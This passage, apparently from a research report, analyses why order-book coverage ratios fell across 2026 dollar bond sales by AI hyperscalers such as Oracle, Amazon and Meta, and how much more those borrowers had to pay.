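| Dollar bond sale | Amount sold | Peak ratio | Final ratio | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February | $25 billion | 5.2x | 4.4x | 16% |
| Alphabet, February | $20 billion | over 5.0x | – | – |
| Amazon, March | $37 billion | 3.4x | 3.2x | 6% |
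| Meta, April | $25 billion | 3.8x | – | – |
| Nvidia, June | $25 billion | 3.4x | – | – |
| SpaceX, June | $25 billion | 3.6x | 2.9x | 19% |
| Amazon, July | $25 billion | 2.5x | 1.6x | 34% |

Oracle's final ratio depends on a chart MUFG published in March, which lists a $109 billion final book for Oracle but doesn't date the sale. It must be the February sale, because orders for Oracle's previous one, in September 2025, peaked at nearly $88 billion, according to Bloomberg, and a final book can't be larger than the peak.

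Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026) confirms that Alphabet's $100 billion of orders was a peak.

Nvidia's final ratio is less certain. Mealha (2026), in *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*, reports roughly $85 billion of orders, while GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* mentions "an $80bn book". If $80 billion is the final book, Nvidia ended at 3.2x and lost only about 6% of its orders. But the $80 billion could also be an earlier count or a more loosely rounded one, so the table leaves that entry blank.

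Peak orders for Meta's bonds fell by $29 billion between its October 2025 sale and its April sale. Coverage for the October sale peaked at 4.2x, and MUFG's final book works out at 3.9x. Comparing that final 3.9x with April's peak of 3.8x would make demand look almost unchanged.

### Splitting Amazon's fall into orders and deal size

Amazon's final orders fell from $119 billion in March to $41 billion in July, a drop of about two-thirds. The amount it sold fell by about one-third, from $37 billion to $25 billion. The July ratio is therefore about half the March ratio:

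**34% of the orders ÷ 68% of the bonds = 51% of the coverage**

The smaller deal made the July ratio look better. If Amazon had tried to sell $37 billion again, $41 billion of orders would have covered it only 1.1 times.

How much demand Amazon lost depends on how investors decide what to order. If they order the same dollar amount whatever the size of the deal, demand fell by two-thirds, as final orders did. If they order in proportion to the deal, because they expect to receive more of a bigger one, March's orders would have been about $80 billion for the smaller sale, and demand fell by half. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that orders grow very little with deal size, which favours the two-thirds estimate. In both cases, some of the missing orders were probably padding.

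Peak orders fell less, by 51%, from $126 billion to $62 billion. Relative to deal size, they fell by only 27%. Investors were less interested in July even at the opening spread, but the bigger change was that fewer of them stayed when the banks cut the spread.

### A July figure based on one deal

Slok's July figure almost certainly rests on Amazon alone. MUFG's *Scale Capital Issuance Extending Duration* (2026) lists the largest technology bond sales up to 8 July, and only one of them was in July. On 24 July, nine days after Slok's note, Hoffman still described Meta as "waiting in the wings" in a 9fin headline.

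No company appears at both ends of the monthly series, which is a serious weakness. February's figure covers Oracle and Alphabet, and July's covers Amazon. Alphabet's next big dollar sale came in August (The Next Web, *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up*, 2026). A line drawn between the two months joins a few separate days on which different companies borrowed, even though it looks like a steady trend in one market.

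Without Amazon's July sale, the series for strictly defined hyperscalers would end with Meta's sale in April, at a peak of 3.8x. Adding Nvidia and SpaceX would extend it to late June at about the same level. Coverage would still have fallen by roughly 30% from February, but not below 2x.

Amazon's result is hard to attribute to bad luck, though. The three $25 billion sales between April and June peaked between 3.4x and 3.8x, even with borrowers as different as Meta and SpaceX. Amazon's 2.5x is far below that range. The market was also open to other borrowers that week. The consulting firm Accenture sold $5 billion of bonds the day after Amazon's sale and drew $19 billion of orders, or 3.8x, according to Informa Connect's *And Then There Was One More*.

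### Different borrowers with different ratings

Oracle was a much riskier borrower than Amazon. Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026) puts Oracle's debt at nearly four times its equity, compared with about half for Amazon. Oracle also paid a much higher yield, which might have attracted more orders regardless of market conditions and may explain part of the gap between the two companies' order books.

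Alphabet's sale shows that yield can't explain most of the fall. Alphabet paid a spread of 95 basis points on its forty-year bond in February and Amazon paid 125 in July, yet Alphabet's peak coverage ratio was twice as high. Alphabet did sell $5 billion less, and it is slightly safer. S&P rates it AA+, one step above Amazon, and its debt is only 0.18 times its equity, though Amazon's ratio of debt to equity is also well below the average of about 0.8 for companies in the S&P 500.

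Long bonds made up a slightly smaller share of Amazon's July sale than of Oracle's in February, so Amazon did not offer a less popular mix of maturities.

Comparing each company with itself avoids the problem of differences in credit rating between companies. Peak orders still fell by 23% for Meta between October and April, and by half for Amazon between March and July.

Amazon's November 2025 sale, however, ended with roughly $40 billion of orders on Hoffman and Laniyan's figures, almost exactly the same as its July 2026 sale. The ratio of final orders to bonds sold fell from 2.7x to 1.6x between the two sales because Amazon sold $10 billion more bonds in July.

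The drop since March partly reflects how extraordinary the March book was. But Amazon had to pay 40 basis points more on its forty-year bond in July than in November to end with the same orders, so demand was weaker in July.

### Do larger deals explain it?

Coverage ratios tend to fall as deals grow, and the largest order books on record seem to show this. The final order books below come from MUFG's March chart, except the one for Amazon's July sale.

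| Dollar bond sale | Amount sold | Final book | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February 2026 | $25 billion | $109 billion | 4.4x |
| Mars, 2025 | $26 billion | $114 billion | 4.4x |
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | $116 billion | 3.9x |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $37 billion | $119 billion | 3.2x |
| CVS, 2018 | $40 billion | $113 billion | 2.8x |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | $41 billion | 1.6x |

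The top five rows exaggerate the pattern. MUFG picked these sales because they had the biggest order books, so their order totals are similar and the ratio of orders to deal size has to fall as deals get larger. The rows are better evidence of a practical ceiling on total orders. By March 2026, no investment-grade company had finished a dollar bond sale with more than $119 billion of orders. Amazon would have needed about $161 billion in March to match Oracle's ratio.

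Deal size can therefore explain Amazon's ratio in March but not in July, when Amazon sold the same amount as Oracle had and ended with 62% fewer orders. Hotchkiss and colleagues' estimates, extrapolated to deals far larger than those they studied, imply that the drop in deal size from $37 billion to $25 billion should have raised Amazon's final ratio by about 0.8, to roughly 4x.

The total amount the whole group had borrowed by July may be one reason for the fall, whereas the effect of a single deal's size is a flaw in the comparison. Investors who had bought Amazon's bonds in March still owned many of them, so each sale may have used up some of the demand for the next.

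### Investment-grade sales in general

Coverage fell far less in the market as a whole, which suggests that the drop for technology companies was not just part of a general decline in orders. Ma reports that the investment-grade ratio in Slok's chart fell by about half a point between February and July. Bloomberg's year-to-date average stayed at about 4x from March to July, but that average is slow to reflect a weak month because it includes all the earlier ones.

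Weekly averages are better for this purpose. Informa Connect (2026) puts average coverage at 3.54x in the week of Oracle's sale. In the week of Amazon's July sale it was 3.17x, compared with 4.02x for the first half of the year.

| Week of | Market average | Peak ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February | 3.54x | 5.2x | 4.4x |
| Amazon, July | 3.17x | 2.5x | 1.6x |
| Change | −0.4 | −2.7 | −2.7 |

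The market average fell by about 0.4 between these two weeks, while the ratio for the hyperscaler's own sale fell by 2.7, so a general decline in orders could explain perhaps a seventh of the drop. The 0.4 fall may not reflect a general decline at all, since the average had already fallen by more, from 4.31x in January to 3.54x in Oracle's week, when bond buyers were supposedly at their most enthusiastic.

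The hyperscalers may also have pulled the market average down. BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* (2026) calculates that hyperscalers and SpaceX accounted for 13.3% of US dollar investment-grade bonds sold in the first half of the year. If the average weights deals by size, a fall of about 3 in the coverage ratio for 13% of the market would lower the average by about 0.4, which is most of the half-point fall in Slok's chart. If it counts each deal equally, a few very large sales would barely affect it. It is unclear from Slok's note which method he used.

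Bloomberg was inconsistent about which order book it compared with the market average. In June it compared SpaceX's final book with the average of about four times, as Treasury & Risk reports, and in July it compared Amazon's peak book with the same figure. The conclusion holds in both cases because SpaceX and Amazon were below average on either measure. The peak books for Amazon in March, Meta in April and Nvidia in June were also below average. Only Oracle and Alphabet beat it. Coverage for the big technology companies therefore went from unusually high in February to slightly below average in the spring, and then to very low in July.

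### Which deals produced the fall

The 5x figure comes from Oracle's and Alphabet's sales, and the figure below 2x comes from Amazon's July sale. Amazon's March sale lowered the ratio mainly because it was so large.

The five $25 billion sales show most clearly how orders fell between February and July. Peak orders were $129 billion for Oracle in February, $96 billion for Meta in April and $62 billion for Amazon in July. About half of the drop had occurred by the end of April, more than two months before Amazon's sale. Final orders also fell, from $109 billion for Oracle to $73 billion for SpaceX in June and $41 billion for Amazon.

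The first half of the fall is harder to interpret because Oracle gave investors unusual reasons to order in February, including a high yield and a promise not to sell more bonds that year. Alphabet also drew a large order book, so Oracle's was probably not a complete exception. The only evidence for the second half is a single sale by Amazon, but Amazon had borrowed in the same market four months earlier, and its orders fell far more than its deal size did.

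## How did investors and analysts explain the smaller order books?

Investors and analysts mostly blamed the quantity of bonds on sale, and few questioned whether Amazon could repay. They disagreed about why the quantity mattered. Some thought funds could buy little more AI debt, while others thought funds could buy more but were holding money back for the next sale. Several managers also doubted that AI data centres would earn enough over thirty years, and some pointed to interest rates or falling technology shares.

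### How much had the companies borrowed?

Published totals for roughly the same months range from $182 billion to $489 billion, because they cover different borrowers, currencies and kinds of debt.

| Total for 2026 | Counted to | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $182 billion | 8 July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX, dollar bonds only |
| $194 billion | 7 July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, all currencies |
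| $244 billion | 9 July | The same four plus Nvidia and SpaceX, all currencies |
| $270 billion | early July | All AI-related bonds, by Bank of America's count |
| $335 billion | 7 July | All AI-linked debt worldwide |
| $489 billion | late July | AI-related bonds and loans worldwide, by Goldman Sachs's count |

The three smallest totals differ almost entirely because they count different companies and currencies. Murugaboopathy's $194 billion covers four hyperscalers. Including the fifth, Microsoft, would not change that total, because it had sold no bonds in 2026, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026). Adding the $25 billion each that Nvidia and SpaceX sold gives the $244 billion in TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026). JRJ's $182 billion covers the same six companies but leaves out about $62 billion that Alphabet and Amazon raised in other currencies.

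The wider totals are harder to reconcile. Bank of America's $270 billion, reported in Fortune (2026), and the $335 billion from Transport Topics both include borrowers beyond the six, but they evidently differ in which ones they count. The $489 billion includes loans, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. Axios also cites S&P Global's figure of $302 billion for the five hyperscalers, which includes shares they sold and so isn't directly comparable with the far lower counts of their bonds alone.

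The six companies had sold $182 billion of dollar bonds in 2026, compared with less than $13 billion by the same point in 2025. They accounted for almost 15% of US investment-grade sales in 2026 and more than half of the growth in those sales. June was the busiest month of the year for AI debt, with $115 billion sold worldwide, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Amazon's sale came one week later.

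Investors who held back in July because they expected many more bonds were right about the supply, which exceeded forecasts. In July Goldman Sachs expected the five hyperscalers to sell about $250 billion of bonds in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027. UBS raised its 2026 forecast from $230–240 billion to $275–285 billion at the end of that month. Sales had reached $296 billion by early November, JRJ reports. Morgan Stanley, cited in Zawya (2026), forecast nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt of all kinds for the year, and 金融界 puts the total at $599 billion by 29 November.

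### Funds that run out of room

Many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry. Suppose a $10 billion fund can put at most 2% of its money into any one company. If it already owns $180 million of Amazon's bonds, it can buy only $20 million more unless it sells some, whatever spread Amazon offers.

A fund that limits its possible losses can hold far fewer long bonds than short ones. If yields rise by the same amount, Amazon's new thirty-year bond loses about three times as much value as its five-year bond. JRJ reports that, by UBS's calculations, the five hyperscalers make up about 4.5% of the US investment-grade index by market value, but 6% when each bond is also weighted by how sensitive its price is to yields. In 2024 the figures were 2.6% and 3.3%.

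Zach Ablon, who runs the credit sales desk at Goldman Sachs, said in the bank's *How AI Debt Is Reshaping the Credit Market* (2026) that in the first quarter about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the thirty-year bonds in a large AI deal, but by the end of the second quarter only about half as many did. He gave three possible reasons: the bonds had performed badly, the insurers were near their limits, and the companies kept raising their spending plans. The drop shows that large, long-term buyers had pulled back, not just hedge funds looking for a quick profit, but it doesn't prove that the insurers' limits were the cause.

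By Goldman's count, AI borrowers sold about 18% of all US investment-grade bonds in 2026, up from 7% in 2025 and 1% in 2024. Their share of bonds of 15 years or more was 40% in 2026. Amazon had the largest weight of any company in the index when adjusted for price sensitivity, up from 20th a year earlier. Ablon said insurers used to wait for companies to sell thirty-year bonds and were pleased when the hyperscalers first did so.

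Amanda Lynam, Goldman's head of credit strategy research, calculated that the hyperscalers could sell another $510 billion of bonds before they matched the three largest borrowers in the index. Those borrowers are US banks, and none has more than $175 billion of bonds in the index. Her figure seems to come from multiplying $175 billion by five companies, which gives $875 billion, and subtracting their existing dollar debt, which Sage Advisory put at a little over $360 billion.

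Some of Goldman's clients thought the $510 billion estimate was too high. They already own many technology shares and few bank shares, so they have less appetite for technology bonds when they consider their whole portfolios. They also pointed out that the hyperscalers' debt has unusually long maturities. Even so, the estimate leaves room for several years of borrowing at the 2025 pace, or well over a year at the faster pace Goldman forecast for 2027.

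Exposure limits can't fully explain the smaller order books, because some funds had more room in July than before. Many managers try to hold roughly what is in the index, and investment-grade indices usually don't cap one company's share. Slok (2026) calculates in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* that the hyperscalers' share of the US index rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026. A manager who wanted to match the index therefore had to buy more of their bonds. Quartz (2026) makes the same point about passive funds, which buy whatever enters the index.

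### Saving money for the next sale

Brij Khurana, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said investors did not want too much of any one borrower's debt because the same company would probably sell more bonds in a few months, JRJ reports. Travis King, who heads investment-grade corporate debt at the investment manager Voya, said everybody knew more AI bonds were coming and wanted to keep some money for the next deal, according to 后.

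A fund in this position can still buy, but it expects a better price later, and recent sales supported that expectation. Murugaboopathy reports that 78 of 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 had higher yields on 28 July than at issue, so most buyers could have got a better yield by waiting. Rising Treasury yields explain part of the increase. According to Sage Advisory, each huge sale pushed spreads up, and they then settled and partly recovered.

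Investors also doubted that higher costs would make the companies borrow less. Campe Goodman of Wellington thought competition in AI was so fierce that the companies seemed ready to sell tens of billions of dollars of bonds regardless of market conditions. Ryan Jungk of Newfleet Asset Management complained that the companies did not necessarily care whether they were flooding the market, according to 许 in *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*. Lynam of Goldman similarly thought the companies would probably still find their investments worthwhile at a slightly higher cost of capital.

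Bond managers have an interest in saying such things, since they earn more if borrowers believe buyers are reluctant. But their explanation fits Oracle's February sale, when the company promised to sell bonds only once that year and drew a record order book. It fits Amazon's July sale less well, since Amazon gave a similar but weaker assurance and still lost a third of its orders. A fund that treats AI as a single risk may have been saving money for Meta or Alphabet instead.

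Waiting is also risky for a manager whose results clients compare with an index. If the companies borrow less than expected, their bonds rise and a fund that held back does worse than its rivals. Jungk said getting technology debt wrong would more or less decide a manager's year. John Lloyd's team at Janus Henderson took that risk and held fewer hyperscaler bonds than the index, because the team had long expected AI spending to exceed the usual forecasts.

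Not everyone saw frequent borrowing as a problem. Gregoire Pesques, who oversees global bonds at the asset manager Amundi, thought it would make the bonds easier to trade and give investors more chances to profit from price differences between them. Dan Mead, who runs investment-grade underwriting at Bank of America, defended the huge deals, saying that a company that sells bonds only once or twice a year can borrow more cheaply and with less market risk. However, his bank earns fees from such deals, and he was describing the benefit to the borrower.

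### Will the data centres pay for thirty-year debt?

Mariya Entina of DoubleLine said that investors in thirty-year bonds usually want a very stable business with clear returns, and that the long-run profits from AI spending were still in question. DoubleLine preferred to lend for shorter periods. Pramod Atluri, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, worried more about technological change, because nobody can predict what the industry will look like in ten years. Ablon made the same point by noting that Amazon was selling books online thirty years ago.

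This concern matters much less for a three-year bond, which Amazon can repay from its existing businesses, than for a forty-year bond, whose repayment depends on what Amazon earns in the 2060s.

In its report of 27 July, UBS listed doubt about returns among the causes of weaker demand. Customers were switching to cheaper AI models, while memory and other hardware were getting more expensive. Both could reduce the profits of AI developers and of the hyperscalers that rent computers to them. UBS also thought investors wanted more compensation for long-term lending because they were less sure how soon the spending would produce revenue. *The Market Is Asking Questions* (Slok, 2026) describes a related worry that AI income may not cover the cost of capital before the chips and data centres lose their value.

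Investors had been much less worried in the winter. Anders Persson, who runs fixed income at the asset manager Nuveen, said in March that buyers' willingness to lend for 30, 40 or even 100 years showed they were very comfortable with the balance of risk and reward (Fortune, 2026).

Some of the news that people later cited came too late to affect Amazon's order book. In mid-July, after the sale, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model that cost much less than the leading US ones. Alphabet's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004 also became known after the sale. Investors may well have worried about cheaper Chinese models before the sale, though, because such models were already popular.

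### The case that the borrowers were still safe

Moody's wrote in July that "credit metrics are still very strong for most of these companies", but that their heavy borrowing was materially changing their balance sheets. Before the large sales of 2026, Lloyd had said that Alphabet and Meta could borrow much more and remain strong, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026). "If AI blows up, it will be bad for their equity", he said, but he expected their debt to stay very solid. Nathaniel Rosenbaum, a strategist at JPMorgan, called the surge in their borrowing a net positive for the market's credit quality.

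Goldman estimated that the hyperscalers could add around $2 trillion of debt and keep their investment-grade ratings. That is about four times the $510 billion Lynam thought the US bond market could absorb before the hyperscalers' debts matched those of the largest banks. Investors could therefore reach the limit of how much hyperscaler debt they can hold long before the companies borrowed too much to keep those ratings.

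The sources disagree on how much debt the companies had relative to their earnings. Quartz expected most hyperscalers to owe 0.4 to 0.7 times their annual earnings even after their new bonds. Morgan Stanley, cited in JRJ, put the group at 1.8 times, double the figure for the third quarter of 2025 and rising by about 0.3 each quarter. Oracle probably explains some of the gap, because UBS put its ratio above 4.

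The argument that these companies have strong credit is much more convincing for Alphabet and Amazon than for Oracle. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* argues that the highest-rated companies can absorb the spending, while BBB-rated ones face more strain. Two days after Amazon's sale, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to FactSet (2026).

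A strong borrower's bonds can still lose money. If spreads on Amazon's bonds keep rising, a fund that sells them early takes a loss, even if Amazon eventually repays every dollar. Lloyd could therefore consider hyperscaler debt very safe and still own less of it than the index did.

### Interest rates and technology shares

UBS's remaining reason was interest rates. The thirty-year Treasury yield had risen by about 30 basis points in the month before its report, which lowered the price of every long bond. Goodman said this made him more cautious about long corporate bonds in particular. In an ordinary recession, spreads rise but Treasury yields usually fall, so investors' gains from lower yields partly offset their losses from wider spreads. After a supply shock, such as a war that raises oil prices, inflation can push up Treasury yields while spreads are also rising, and long corporate bonds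 then lose value from both. Wellington had modestly reduced its exposure to them.

Higher yields also attract some buyers. In Goldman Sachs' *Will AI-Driven Corporate Debt Strain Credit Markets?*, Max Lukianchikov attributes the earlier strong demand for AI debt to investors who cared about total yield and largely ignored credit risk. A rise in Treasury yields should have appealed to these investors, and would have reduced demand only if they feared further rises.

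Falling shares could reduce bond orders at institutions that own both. Lloyd said that some investors already had so much technology in their share portfolios that they were less willing to add technology bonds, according to 后. But in October 2025, Meta's bond sale drew a record order book even as its shares plunged. In July 2026, Goldman's credit traders described "carnage" in their market while the S&P 500 barely moved, according to Brian Garrett, who runs derivatives trading at the bank. Technology shares could still have been a cause, since they can fall while the wider index stays flat, but bond investors were clearly reacting to something that most shareholders were not.

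### Which explanation fits the orders?

The explanations make different predictions about which borrowers and maturities should lose orders.

| Explanation | Whose orders should fall | Which maturities should suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Funds near their limits | AI borrowers | Long, if funds count price risk |
| Waiting for the next sale | AI borrowers likely to return soon | All |
| Doubt about AI's returns | AI borrowers, especially weaker ones | Long |
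| Rising interest rates | All companies | Long |
| Falling technology shares | Technology companies | All |

Interest rates are the least convincing explanation as the main cause, because orders for other companies' bonds did not fall much. Coverage for the whole investment-grade market slipped by only about half a point between February and July, and the day after Amazon's sale, Accenture drew orders for 3.8 times the bonds it was selling. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) describes the same division in September, when buyers were cautious about AI-related bonds but bid strongly for those of banks and industrial companies.

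Doubt about AI's long-run returns could explain part of the fall. In Oracle's February sale, the thirty-year bond had about 7% more coverage than the five-year one, but in Amazon's later sale the five-year bond had about 13% more. This means the thirty-year bond lost roughly a fifth of its coverage relative to the five-year one, while peak coverage for the whole deal fell by half. If investors had turned only against long bonds, the gap between the two maturities should have become much wider, so most of the fall must have affected short and long bonds alike.

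Even the weak demand for long bonds may not reflect investors' doubts, because the companies were also selling unusually many of them. UBS found that 32% of the technology bonds sold in 2026 had maturities over ten years, compared with an average of 19% since 2024. MUFG (2026) attributes the growing extra cost of long technology debt to this heavy supply. JRJ reports that in September Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan put the year's borrowing by the hyperscalers and Nvidia, including vehicles that lease them data centres, at 68% of the US Treasury's new long-term borrowing, adjusted for maturity.

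The quantity of bonds being sold therefore explains more than any other cause. It explains why coverage fell largely for AI borrowers, and why it fell across maturities but somewhat more for long bonds. It also fits the timing, since Amazon's older bonds fell on the day the company announced a new sale.

It is harder to say whether funds had reached their limits or were waiting for a better price. A fund at its limit can't buy at any spread, but one that is waiting will buy if the spread is high enough. Some of the orders Amazon lost when its banks cut the spreads were surely padded, but many probably came from investors who had room for the bonds and thought the final price was too high. Limits better explain the insurers that Ablon no longer saw in the order books.

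A cut in AI spending would be a better test. If investors mainly feared more supply, hyperscaler bonds should rise on the news, because the companies would need to borrow less. If they mainly doubted that AI would be profitable, the news might confirm their doubts, and the bonds could fall with the shares. Ablon thought the bonds could rise strongly after such a cut, even as shares in some data-centre suppliers fell.

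### A speed bump or a limit?

Slok drew the mildest conclusion, writing in Apollo's *Cover Ratios for Hyperscaler Bonds Declining* (2026) that investors might need wider spreads to absorb more hyperscaler bonds. JPMorgan's strategists wrote on 14 July that investors were "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance", as Ma reports. John Servidea, who helps run JPMorgan's investment-grade lending business, said in August that the market would eventually absorb the bonds but that their size and speed had caused "indigestion", according to JRJ.

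UBS called the setback a speed bump and thought buyers had become selective after accepting almost anything. It expected them to favour companies that could show growing cloud revenue, firm orders and steady profit margins. This explanation gives the companies' finances a larger role than JPMorgan's does. If UBS is right, Amazon could win back buyers with good results even while it keeps borrowing, but under JPMorgan's explanation it would mostly need to borrow more slowly or pay more.

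Goldman's traders were the most pessimistic in July. Jeffrey Papai, who trades investment-grade bonds there, wrote that $25 billion of new AI bonds was now enough to strain the market, when it had once taken more than $75 billion. He thought investors' capacity to take on more had shrunk sharply. To help the market absorb the next round, he wanted the companies to slow down, give clearer guidance, vary the currencies and maturities of their bonds, and borrow a larger share from banks and private funds. Lower bond prices would also bring in new buyers, but Papai feared that a full sell-off would spread to shares and to other companies' bonds.

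Lynam, at the same bank, was calmer. In her 9 July report she warned about the limits of the bond market, but by 3 August she said Goldman was "not concerned about access to capital" for AI. She expected private lenders and foreign bond markets to supply the money that US bond funds would not, and thought a company could reassure investors by promising not to return to the market for several quarters. Goldman had helped lead Amazon's sale and stood to earn fees from later ones, so it had a reason to sound reassuring in public. This makes Papai's warning more persuasive, although his $25 billion threshold is based largely on one summer.

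## How much more did the borrowers have to pay?

Technology companies paid more to borrow as coverage fell. The new-issue concession rose from roughly zero in February to about 20 basis points on Amazon's long bonds in July.

| Dollar bond sale | Peak coverage | New-issue concession |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February | 5.2x | −1 bp (average) |
| Nvidia, June | 3.4x | 5 bp (long bonds) |
| Amazon, July | 2.5x | over 20 bp (long bonds) |

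The last two concessions come from BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026). Three sales by three companies can't prove much, but Hillebrand and colleagues also found higher concessions when order books were smaller. Murugaboopathy reports that the median hyperscaler concession rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, though the latest reading comes from a single Amazon sale.

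The full spread followed coverage less closely. The spread on Amazon's forty-year bond was 85 basis points in November 2025, about 120 in March and 125 in July. Nearly all of the increase had come by March, when Amazon drew a record final order book.

### How far did spreads widen?

Median spreads on new bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose by about 10 basis points, whatever the maturity.

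| Maturity | Median spread, 2025 | Median spread, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 years | 30 bp | 40 bp |
| 5–7 years | 50 bp | 60 bp |
| Over 20 years | 108.5 bp | 118 bp |

These medians combine the cheap borrowing of February with the more expensive borrowing of July, so they understate how much costs had risen by the summer.

Bank of America's estimate is much larger. In mid-July it found that bonds from the five hyperscalers yielded about 60 basis points more than other blue-chip bonds of similar rating and maturity, the largest premium of any investment-grade sector. Yet MUFG puts the average technology spread on 17 July at 83 basis points, only 7 more than the investment-grade index. Part of the difference between the two estimates is that most hyperscalers have better ratings than the average company in the index, so they should pay a lower spread than the index. But the premium can't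 be 60 basis points on every bond. Amazon's ten-year bond paid a total spread of 80 basis points, so a premium of 60 would mean that similar companies paid only 20. Oracle and the very long bonds probably raise the average a good deal.

*Après-moi, le déluge* (Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga, 2026) compares companies in the same rating tier. In November 2025, BBB-rated technology and industrial companies both had spreads of around 100 basis points. By the end of June 2026, technology spreads were about 10 basis points wider and industrial spreads about 10 narrower. That gap of about 20 basis points is probably a better guide to the general premium than either 7 or 60.

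Spreads also widened after the companies had sold their bonds. 华尔街见闻 reports that UBS found increases of 20 to 50 basis points on some technology bonds, especially those of 20 years or more, and spreads on SpaceX's longest bonds widened even more. Of the hyperscaler bonds sold since early 2025, about 79% had a wider spread in mid-July than on their first day of trading, and their prices had fallen by an average of 3.3 points, according to Bloomberg data in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Investors bear that loss, because the interest on a fixed-rate bond doesn't change. The company pays more only when it borrows again, because investors compare its new bonds with its old ones, which are now cheaper.

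Credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, moved in the same direction. According to UBS, insuring Alphabet's or Amazon's debt cost 10 to 15 basis points a year more than insuring Microsoft's, and Meta's cost about 20 more than theirs. These gaps had opened since March. Microsoft had sold no bonds in 2026, so the pattern is consistent with heavy borrowing raising the others' costs. Oracle's CDS were much higher, at 189 basis points on 17 July, compared with 51 for the investment-grade CDS index.

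In a note carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), PIMCO compared Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds with the same companies' euro bonds and found that the dollar bonds had done worse. A company is about equally likely to default in either currency, so the difference must come mostly from the larger supply of dollar bonds or from weaker demand for them.

### Why long bonds moved most

A ten-year bond normally pays a smaller spread than a thirty-year bond from the same company. According to UBS, the gap in late July averaged about 42 basis points for hyperscalers and 22 for companies that had sold investment-grade bonds of several maturities in 2026. Amazon's gap was 30 basis points when it sold its July bonds.

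PIMCO calculates that by late May the big tech companies had sold 13% of the year's ten-year corporate bonds but over 30% of the thirty-year ones. Other companies sold few thirty-year bonds, so investors who wanted long-term debt from them had little to choose from. That helped keep the gap narrow for those companies.

Long bonds also give investors less protection against a further rise in spreads. Amazon's new thirty-year bond paid 110 basis points a year over Treasuries, but its price falls by about 1.4% if its spread widens by 10 basis points. A widening of 8 basis points would therefore cancel a full year of the extra income. The five-year bond paid 55 basis points over Treasuries, but its spread would have to widen by more than 12 basis points to cancel a year of its extra income. Investors who expected more huge sales had good reason to ask for higher spreads on the long bonds first.

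UBS did not consider the gap extreme. The difference between ten- and thirty-year investment-grade spreads reached 80 to 85 basis points during the merger boom of 2013–2015, when companies borrowed heavily to buy one another. It was 60 to 65 in late 2016, when new rules required large banks to issue debt that could absorb losses. UBS expected hyperscalers' long spreads to widen by another 10 to 15 basis points over about six months. If their ten-year spreads stayed the same, the gap would reach 52 to 57, not far below the late-2016 level. But the earlier figures cover the whole investment-grade market. In 2026 that market's gap was small and the hyperscalers' was nearly twice as large, so investors were demanding more extra yield on hyperscalers' long bonds than on other companies'.

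### How much came from Treasury yields?

Treasury yields also rose, which makes borrowing more expensive even if spreads stay the same. The yields on Oracle's and Amazon's ten-year bonds imply that the ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 4.28% on 2 February to 4.5% on 7 July. That 22-basis-point increase is about twice the rise in the hyperscalers' median spreads. The spread mattered more for Amazon's forty-year bond, because it had risen by 40 basis points since November.

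In the weeks after Amazon's sale, its bonds lost value mainly because Treasury yields rose. By 21 July the thirty- and forty-year bonds had fallen about two points, but their spreads had barely widened, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. For the thirty-year bond, that fall equals a rise of about 15 basis points in yield. The median hyperscaler bond sold in 2026 yielded 22 basis points more on 28 July than at issue, according to Murugaboopathy, but that increase also includes changes in both Treasury yields and spreads.

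The companies' borrowing may have pushed up Treasury yields. Pension funds and insurers can buy a thirty-year Amazon bond instead of a Treasury. A bank that buys the Amazon bond often sells a Treasury to protect itself against changes in interest rates. BNY found that thirty-year Treasury yields and hyperscaler spreads began rising together in late June. Over 2026, banks and broker-dealers cut their holdings of long Treasuries by 12% and raised those of investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%.

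If this effect is large, the spread understates what AI borrowing costs, and every company and government that borrows in dollars pays more too. There is little evidence that it is large. PIMCO attributed 38 points of the 51-point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield between late February and late May to changed expectations of Federal Reserve policy, and 13 to the term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending longer. AI borrowing should mainly affect the term premium. PIMCO's estimate depends on a model and ends before the big June and July sales, but TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) also describes the US deficit, inflation and weaker Japanese demand as more important than AI borrowing. Experts still disagreed about the effect in November, according to Baird-Remba's *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the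 wall?* (2026).

### What 20 basis points costs

For a sale the size of Amazon's, an extra 20 basis points is a small sum:

**$25 billion × 0.20% = $50 million a year**

Amazon's July bonds have an average maturity of nearly 15 years, so an extra 20 basis points on every tranche would add about $730 million in interest over the bonds' lives.

Amazon spent $173 billion on property and equipment in the year to June, or about $475 million a day (Amazon, 2026). A year of the extra interest would pay for about two and a half hours of that spending. Amazon's operations generated $161.4 billion over the same period.

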